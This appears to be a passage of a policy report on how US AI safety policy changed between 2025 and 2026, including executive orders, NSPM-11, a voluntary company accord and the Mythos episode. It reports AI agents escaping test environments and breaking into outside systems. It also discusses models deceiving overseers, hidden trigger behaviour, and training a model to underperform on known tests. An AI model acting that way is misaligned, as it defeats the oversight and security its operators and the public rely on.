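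In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy, in ways that officials had trouble tracking. Its chairmen compared the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms firms whose equipment American carriers kept buying for years after Congress warned against it. The committee also found that Chinese models could behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The kind of test CAISI had published has this limit, because a fixed set of questions may miss a weakness that appears only under a particular trigger.

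### Interpretability, control and robustness

The Plan is most candid about AI itself in its section on research, which states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It explains that experts know in general how language models work but often cannot say why a model produced a particular output. This makes it hard to predict what a system will do, and therefore hard to use it in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

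The AI Action Plan proposed a programme on interpretability, robustness and "AI control systems", led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Science Foundation. Robustness research tries to make a model behave properly when someone feeds it deceptive input. The plan did not define control systems, a term that in ordinary engineering refers to systems that keep a machine doing what its operator wants. AI safety researchers use "AI control" to mean methods that would prevent harm even if a model were deliberately working against its overseers.

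The AI Action Plan also called for the three subjects to have priority in a new national plan for AI research. It proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation that had argued for more work on interpretability, called the Plan's research agenda "ambitious and far-reaching" and recognised in it forward-looking proposals like those it had heard elsewhere. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, listed interpretability and model behaviour first among several high-stakes gaps where Washington might have to do more. Since the Plan has a section on that subject, the two assessments are compatible if it picked the right research but gave it too little urgency. That is probably the best reading of the AEI article, which also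 praised the Plan's boldness.

### Did the third danger survive?

Biden's 2023 definition named three dangers. The Plan plainly covers two of them, weapons and cyberattacks, but the third, the evasion of human control through deception, appears in none of its recommendations. The closest is a call to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, which applies to adversaries' systems. The remaining question is whether the DARPA programme preserved the concern under another description.

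There is a reasonable case that the Plan kept the earlier concern about losing control of AI. Anyone who feared that a model might deceive its operators would want to see inside it, and would fund interpretability research first. Biden's 2024 memorandum suggested interpretability as a research priority in a phrase or two, while the Plan gave it a section and a lead agency. Methods that make a model dependable for an air force should also make it less likely to escape a company's control. A government can also prepare for a danger without describing it in its critics' terms, and the Plan may have avoided talk of runaway AI because it would have sounded like the previous administration.

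The AI Action Plan presents unpredictability as an obstacle to use, and says that solving it would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". By that reasoning, if a company runs a new model only in its own offices to write software, the government has little interest in the model's inner workings until somebody proposes to use it where lives are at stake. An official worried about evasion would want to examine the model immediately, since it can escape from an office as well as from a battlefield. The agents that broke into other companies in the summer of 2026 were in company tests, and the military was not relying on them.

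The Plan's omissions are also evidence against the view that it preserved Biden's approach. Biden's 2024 memorandum called for tests to cover autonomous malicious behaviour. The Plan's list of risks to test for begins with "such as", so it could include that behaviour, but the Plan doesn't name it. Trump's officials thus kept research relevant to loss of control and gave it more prominence than Biden had, but they stopped naming the danger and dropped the explicit instruction to test for it.

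The plan kept the research programme, but this is only weak evidence that officials still believed runaway AI was a risk. An official who thought the idea absurd could have approved every line of the research section to get reliable weapons.

Later documents used language closer to the words missing from the Plan. In June 2026 Trump told national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on his new memorandum. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the September accord and set dates for some of their promises. By the end of the year the companies were to announce a process for internal controls that monitor "the alignment of models" and stop them from entering technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration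 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House was using "alignment" in the researchers' sense, and about American models. The companies also agreed to hire outside auditors by then, though the accord is voluntary. The new wording followed several months of embarrassing incidents, so it shows what the White House had come to accept by late 2026, which may differ from what its officials thought when they wrote the Plan.

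### The replacement of the 2024 memorandum

Biden's National Security Memorandum lasted much longer than his executive order. Trump ordered a 45-day review in January 2025 but did not replace the memorandum until 5 June 2026, when NSPM-11 rescinded both it and its associated guidance (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The delay is hard to interpret. Officials may have found parts of the memorandum useful, since it was largely about adopting AI faster and staying ahead of rivals, or they may have had more pressing things to rewrite.

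Trump built NSPM-11 on four principles. The first two, adoption and adaptation, mean getting advanced models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, from companies or freely available sources. Under assurance, systems must be reliable and controllable, and agencies must protect them from unauthorised interference. Under accountability, agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Biden had also wanted faster adoption, systems that worked and limits on abuse, and much of NSPM-11's vocabulary would have fitted the document it replaced.

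The arrangements for testing companies' models changed more. Biden's memorandum gave AISI a leading role. Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to fifteen officials, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director, but not to the secretary of commerce, whose department includes CAISI. According to the Wall Street Journal story, the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials and omits CAISI. Some of Trump's officials complained that the June executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Testing therefore moved between offices and became more secret.

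Writers who stress the break with earlier policy have mostly focused on priorities. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published by the military affairs site Small Wars Journal, describes a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. On this view, repeated wording is the least reliable evidence of continuity, because an agency under orders to move fast will treat a general reference to civil liberties as a formality.

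Other responses were favourable or mixed. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, was favourable and cited updated military policies and plans to recruit technical experts. The group had earlier welcomed CAISI as a continuation of AISI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts noted that Trump had revoked some of Biden's restrictions and considered what Congress should do next.

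Rocco was assessing programmes and the privacy group was assessing limits on the government, so their judgments conflict less than their tone suggests. On limits, the critics have the stronger argument. The accountability principle protects people from some uses of AI that Trump's supporters particularly dislike, such as censorship, but the firmest new duty in NSPM-11 falls on suppliers. Agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). After the dispute with Anthropic, a company could take that as a warning against insisting on its own safeguards. Biden's reporting rule would have required developers to disclose dangers, whereas Trump's clause gives developers who want military contracts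 a reason to accommodate the government.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting, but neither proposed a way to verify it. The commitment required little new of the United States, because the Pentagon had already promised in a 2022 review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. It was more significant coming from China, which American officials had been pressing to make such a statement.

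Three weeks earlier the Biden administration had put the same rule into a framework that accompanied the National Security Memorandum. The framework forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump probably cancelled it when he rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. Congress had also declared, in its December 2024 defence bill, that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A president can't revoke that declaration on his own, but it is a statement of policy and carries no penalties.

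Trump has not distanced himself from the idea. After the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, Bessent described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, which goes well beyond nuclear weapons. Of the eight measures, this is the one where the later promise goes further than the earlier one, and it has the least written support. In NSPM-11, Trump also told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Crowell & Moring warned that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. Much of the value of the Shenzhen understanding therefore depends on whether the Pentagon keeps that requirement.

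## Why government testing returned in 2026

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, and sixteen months later he signed an order on examining AI models before release. His officials may have inherited staff, methods or worries from the Biden administration, or they may have let the worry go and rediscovered it for reasons of their own. The preserved reading, that concern about AI risk survived under another name, is right only if they inherited some of it.

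Government testing had never quite stopped. AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted Biden's presidency, and CAISI signed more in 2026. In June 2026 the president again ordered testing, with a deadline and roles for several large departments.

### A model that its maker held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose cyber abilities went beyond those of any earlier system. The company declined to release the model to the public because it feared that hackers could use it to attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic shared it with the government and, through Project Glasswing, with a few American technology companies and financial institutions whose software much of the internet depends on. The newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traced Trump's June order to this announcement.

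The White House soon had more power over Mythos than any law or order gave it. Officials cited national security to stop Anthropic from offering the model to more companies, according to press reports summarised by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI gave it to a wider circle of partners. The White House scrutinised that expansion less.

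Officials would probably have treated the two companies more alike if they had been acting only on what the models could do. Politics may explain some of the difference, because the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models. Officials may also have reacted most strongly to the model that alarmed them first.

### The signing that Trump called off

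By May, officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating an executive order and disagreed about how far it should go. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested that the government would review models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines before companies may sell them. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

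Officials also disagreed about who should be in charge. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading testing through CAISI, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn cited. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos. A technology industry source told Axios it was unclear why the Treasury was involved, since other agencies usually handled software flaws.

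The draft executive order invited developers to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. Trump had invited executives to the White House for the signing on 21 May, and some were already travelling when he postponed it. Since the previous evening, he had spoken with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build competing models, and Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March.

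Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something wanted by "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

Sacks had a more specific objection, according to a Politico story that Kahn cited. He feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. He had grounds for the second fear, since Biden's White House had presented its voluntary pledges in 2023 as a step toward binding rules, and its executive order followed within months.

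Other Trump supporters were pushing the opposite way. That same week more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. The day after the cancelled signing, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government safety tests before release, and 87 percent favoured a power to block models that threatened national security. The institute is a campaign group, so its poll needs some caution, but other pollsters found similar results that year.

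Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, twelve days after postponing it. The Washington lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes from the draft in its analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, although some people in the industry had wanted 14. The draft had also listed the director of NIST among the officials to consult, but the signed order instead named his superior, the secretary of commerce.

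The shorter period partly resolved Sacks's complaint about delay, but nothing in the new text dealt with his fear about later administrations. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the May draft also barred compulsory licensing. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delay and "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

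### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump gave officials 60 days to set up the arrangements in section 3, which would work like this:

1. Officials write a classified set of tests of cyber ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks whether a model it is building qualifies, and the director of the NSA decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
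4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait much longer. Thirty days is also the maximum, and Trump set no minimum.

The fourth step resembles Anthropic's recent handling of Mythos, which it gave first to the makers of important software so that they could protect themselves. OpenAI was already calling its own scheme for GPT-5.5 "trusted access". The drafters may have borrowed the idea from the companies. The reporting duty in Biden's order, which covered what companies had to tell the government, included nothing similar.

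Trump's definition counts only cyber ability, while Biden's 2023 definition also covered weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. Under Trump's definition, a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or one that deceived its operators, would not be covered unless it was also skilled at hacking.

One advantage of Trump's definition is that it would cover a model with relatively few parameters but exceptional hacking skills, which Biden's would exclude because it set a minimum size. But Biden's reporting duty could apply before training began, because it depended on computing power. Nobody can measure hacking skills until there is a model to test, and under Trump's approach the developer chooses whether to submit it. If the developer doesn't, both it and the government might never learn that the model qualifies.

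Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. In section 2, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, the federal cyber defence agency and willing companies to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service said the order treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". This fits the Action Plan's argument that testing American models would show what adversaries would soon have.

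Trump had not softened his language about regulation. The June order opens by praising an industry that the government refuses to "stifle", and credits him with removing the previous administration's constraints. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, nevertheless saw the order and the national security memorandum that followed it as signs of "a more cautious, custodial stance". That is a fair description of the order but fits the memorandum less well, since Trump wrote the memorandum largely to get AI into military use faster.

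### Complaints about the framework

The largest developers publicly welcomed the order. Anthropic and OpenAI each called it an important step, and so did Google, according to Newsday. But Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and referred to "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Thierer worried that open-ended orders would give officials control over other things, including content.

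Thierer's point about voluntarism has some merit, because a company that depends on government contracts, or fears what officials might do next, may find it hard to decline. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The firm also thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, which Sacks had feared.

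As the summer went on, companies complained more about secrecy than about the length of the access period. In July a Fortune headline quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describing "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Three days later the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to try to clear up the confusion (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The government did not publish the framework, and smaller AI companies objected.

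The big developers had taken part in the discussions and could ask officials what the rules meant. A smaller company planning a release had to guess, or go to the government to find out. On 9 September, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. They praised his administration's efforts but insisted that the government develop the framework "in a transparent manner".

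There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a published list of the most worrying skills would help attackers. But officials could publish the framework, which covers matters such as who may see a model and how the government protects it, without revealing any tests.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch, and he and the heads of six companies then put their names to a one-page document. Its formal title was "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised four layers of checks:

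- internal controls that monitor its models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking;
- an internal team to make sure those controls work and to fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them.

In June Trump asked officials to examine models. In September he endorsed a plan for companies to examine their own models and hire someone to check, and the government has no part in any of the plan's layers. Crowell & Moring wrote that the White House "apparently went in the other direction". The June order remained in force, however, so a developer can follow the September plan and also have officials examine its models.

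No one can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord sets no common method of testing and names no auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, but competitors who agree on how to behave may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring noted that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

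The accord closely resembles the pledges of July 2023. Both times the White House gathered company leaders, announced voluntary promises about testing and outside scrutiny, and mentioned possible legislation. Five of the accord's six companies had also signed the 2023 pledges: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in July, and Nvidia in a second round that September. The accord goes further on corporate governance, with its auditors and board committees. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, Biden's officials promised an executive order and said they would pursue bipartisan legislation, whereas Trump and the companies said only that new laws might make sense over time.

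Zuckerberg, who had reportedly lobbied against the order in May, called the accord "a significant positive step". In his post, which the Western Journal reproduced, he wrote that the controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology. He had probably objected in May to the government's role, and the accord gave the government no role, though he may instead have changed his mind over the summer.

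Trump kept arguing against restraint. He rejected calls to slow development, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and that month he was also reluctant to agree guardrails with China. His remarks alone don't establish whether he signed off on checks because he thought they would not slow the country down, or whether he signed whatever his advisers and the companies had agreed.

### Why language about control came back

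The companies had promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise is about controlling the model rather than stopping an attacker, so it is closer to the third danger in Biden's 2023 definition than anything in the Action Plan's recommendations or the June order is.

The most likely reason is that over the summer, after Trump signed the June order, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from isolated test environments and reached outside systems, and Anthropic then reported several cases of its own. In section 4 of the order, Trump had told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI, or AI agents, to break into computers. That language assumes a guilty person, and it would not clearly apply to a company whose agent broke in without instructions. By September the disclosures had given both Trump and the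 companies a reason to write about that case.

In June 2025 Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. It was hard then to demonstrate an agent leaving its test environment, but by August 2026 the developers had done so by accident. Official vocabulary did not have to change much to cover this risk. "Hack" was already a security word, and the rest of the accord's first layer names "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", which is almost Lutnick's list in the same order. The accord's drafters seem to have taken CAISI's list and added what they had learned that summer.

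The companies had their own reasons to sign. Two signatories had just admitted to the break-ins, and customers wanted to know that the same would not happen to them. The accord refers to building "trust with customers and the public". A developer in that position would want such a promise in writing even if no official had asked for it.

In early June, before the incidents, Trump had told national security agencies that their AI systems must be "steerable" and "controllable", but he was writing about tools for soldiers and spies. The accord applied a similar idea to models still in training at a company. It was also narrow, since the behaviour that had made the news was breaking into systems, and the quoted promises do not mention deception or self-replication. Biden's officials had named both before anyone could point to a case like this.

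### The Super Intelligence Force and the elections

Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

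None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump asked them to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The list is broad for an administration that had narrowed the official idea of AI risk, and religious conservatives are among the Republicans most suspicious of the technology. But Trump also told the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", and its report is to cover opportunities as well as risks. The 120 days end on 1 February 2027.

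By then the Force will face a different Congress, whose new members take their seats in January. Democrats won the elections of 3 November, with at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, according to early counts in Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. Novak and Engadget both expected Democrats to open investigations that could make it awkward for the AI companies to be close to Trump.

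Two days after the vote, the Justice Department announced its own task force on the technology. The memorandum that created it dates from 13 October, so it was not a reaction to the result. The task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, and will write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It can also ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges or settle a case involving AI. The memorandum commits the department to legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", wording typical of Trump documents since January 2025.

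Trump's own tone did not change after the defeat either. On 6 November RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quoted a post in which he promised, amid local opposition to data centers, to work with states that wanted to get rich from superintelligence. Within two weeks he was talking about joint guardrails with Xi. His interest in guardrails probably did not come from a general turn to caution.

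### Three explanations

Testing could have returned to favour because CAISI had kept the necessary expertise, because cyber incidents and new models gave officials evidence they had lacked, or because voters, allies and companies put pressure on the White House. These explanations predict different things about who wrote the documents, whose wording they used, who took charge and when testing returned.

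| | Expertise kept at CAISI | New evidence | Pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | CAISI staff draft the tests | Cyber and intelligence officials draft them | Advisers and companies settle the terms | Several departments negotiated; the authors are not public |
| Wording | Biology and cyber together, as in AISI's tests | Terms that fit the latest model or incident | Terms that companies already accept | Cyber only in June; biology, chemistry and hacking by models in September |
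| Leadership | Commerce | Agencies that handle the new danger | Political advisers | The NSA decides; the Treasury leads the clearinghouse; Clayton leads the Force |
| Timing | No particular date | Soon after an alarm | After a letter, poll or election | June order two months after Mythos; accord after the break-ins |

The argument that retained expertise helped bring testing back is strongest on method. In October 2024 Biden had told the NSA to develop classified tests of cyber abilities, which is very close to what Trump asked for in June 2026. CAISI's agreements had also accustomed the leading developers to handing over models early. But an official starting from nothing might also have turned to the NSA, since it knows more about hacking than any other agency. CAISI's staff did not necessarily have clearance for the classified information such tests need. Commerce also wanted to lead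 but ended up as one of the departments to consult, which would be odd if its experts had driven the return to testing.

The absence of biology from the June order is further evidence that the administration was not working from an inherited list of dangers. Nearly every official text since 2023, including the Action Plan, had mentioned weapons and cyberattacks together, so an order based on such a list would probably have covered both. Trump's officials covered only cyberattacks, the one thing Mythos was known to be good at. They may have thought that CAISI's voluntary biological tests were enough, but they did not state this in the order.

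New evidence explains the timing well. Trump issued no order on pre-release testing in his first fifteen months in office, but within about six weeks of the Mythos announcement his officials had one ready to sign. The break-ins and the language of control followed the same pattern. New evidence explains less well why the order was nearly dropped after a few phone calls. Officials in several departments seem to have been alarmed, while Trump was apparently easier to talk out of it.

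Public pressure alone doesn't explain the timing of the June order. Republican voters had been uneasy about AI since at least 2021, including when Trump revoked one order on AI and mocked another set of rules as "woke". Pressure from companies better explains the order's terms. Companies that wanted no order got a shorter access period, and Anthropic and OpenAI got the voluntary vetting they supported.

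Public and political pressure may have mattered more for the accord. A Quinnipiac poll found that 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails, according to Hindustan Times. Illinois had required safety audits, California had created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which included many of the accord's principles. A voluntary promise could help the companies argue that legal requirements were unnecessary.

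Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said in June that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The record supports "discovered", because the order followed the alarm over Mythos. But Trump has not restored the compulsory reporting duty he dismantled. He extended the voluntary tests, which had survived his first year back in office.

The government seems to have acted mostly because it rediscovered the risk, prompted by one model and later by a series of break-ins. Its means of acting were partly inherited, and company pressure set the limits. This judgment relies heavily on timing because there is little evidence about who wrote the policy. Drafts of the June order would show who proposed the cyber-only definition and whether anyone argued for including biology. Records of the government's first tests of Mythos would show whether CAISI's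 staff raised the alarm or heard about it from Anthropic. Either set of documents could show that much more was inherited, and starting in January the Democratic committee chairs will be able to request both.
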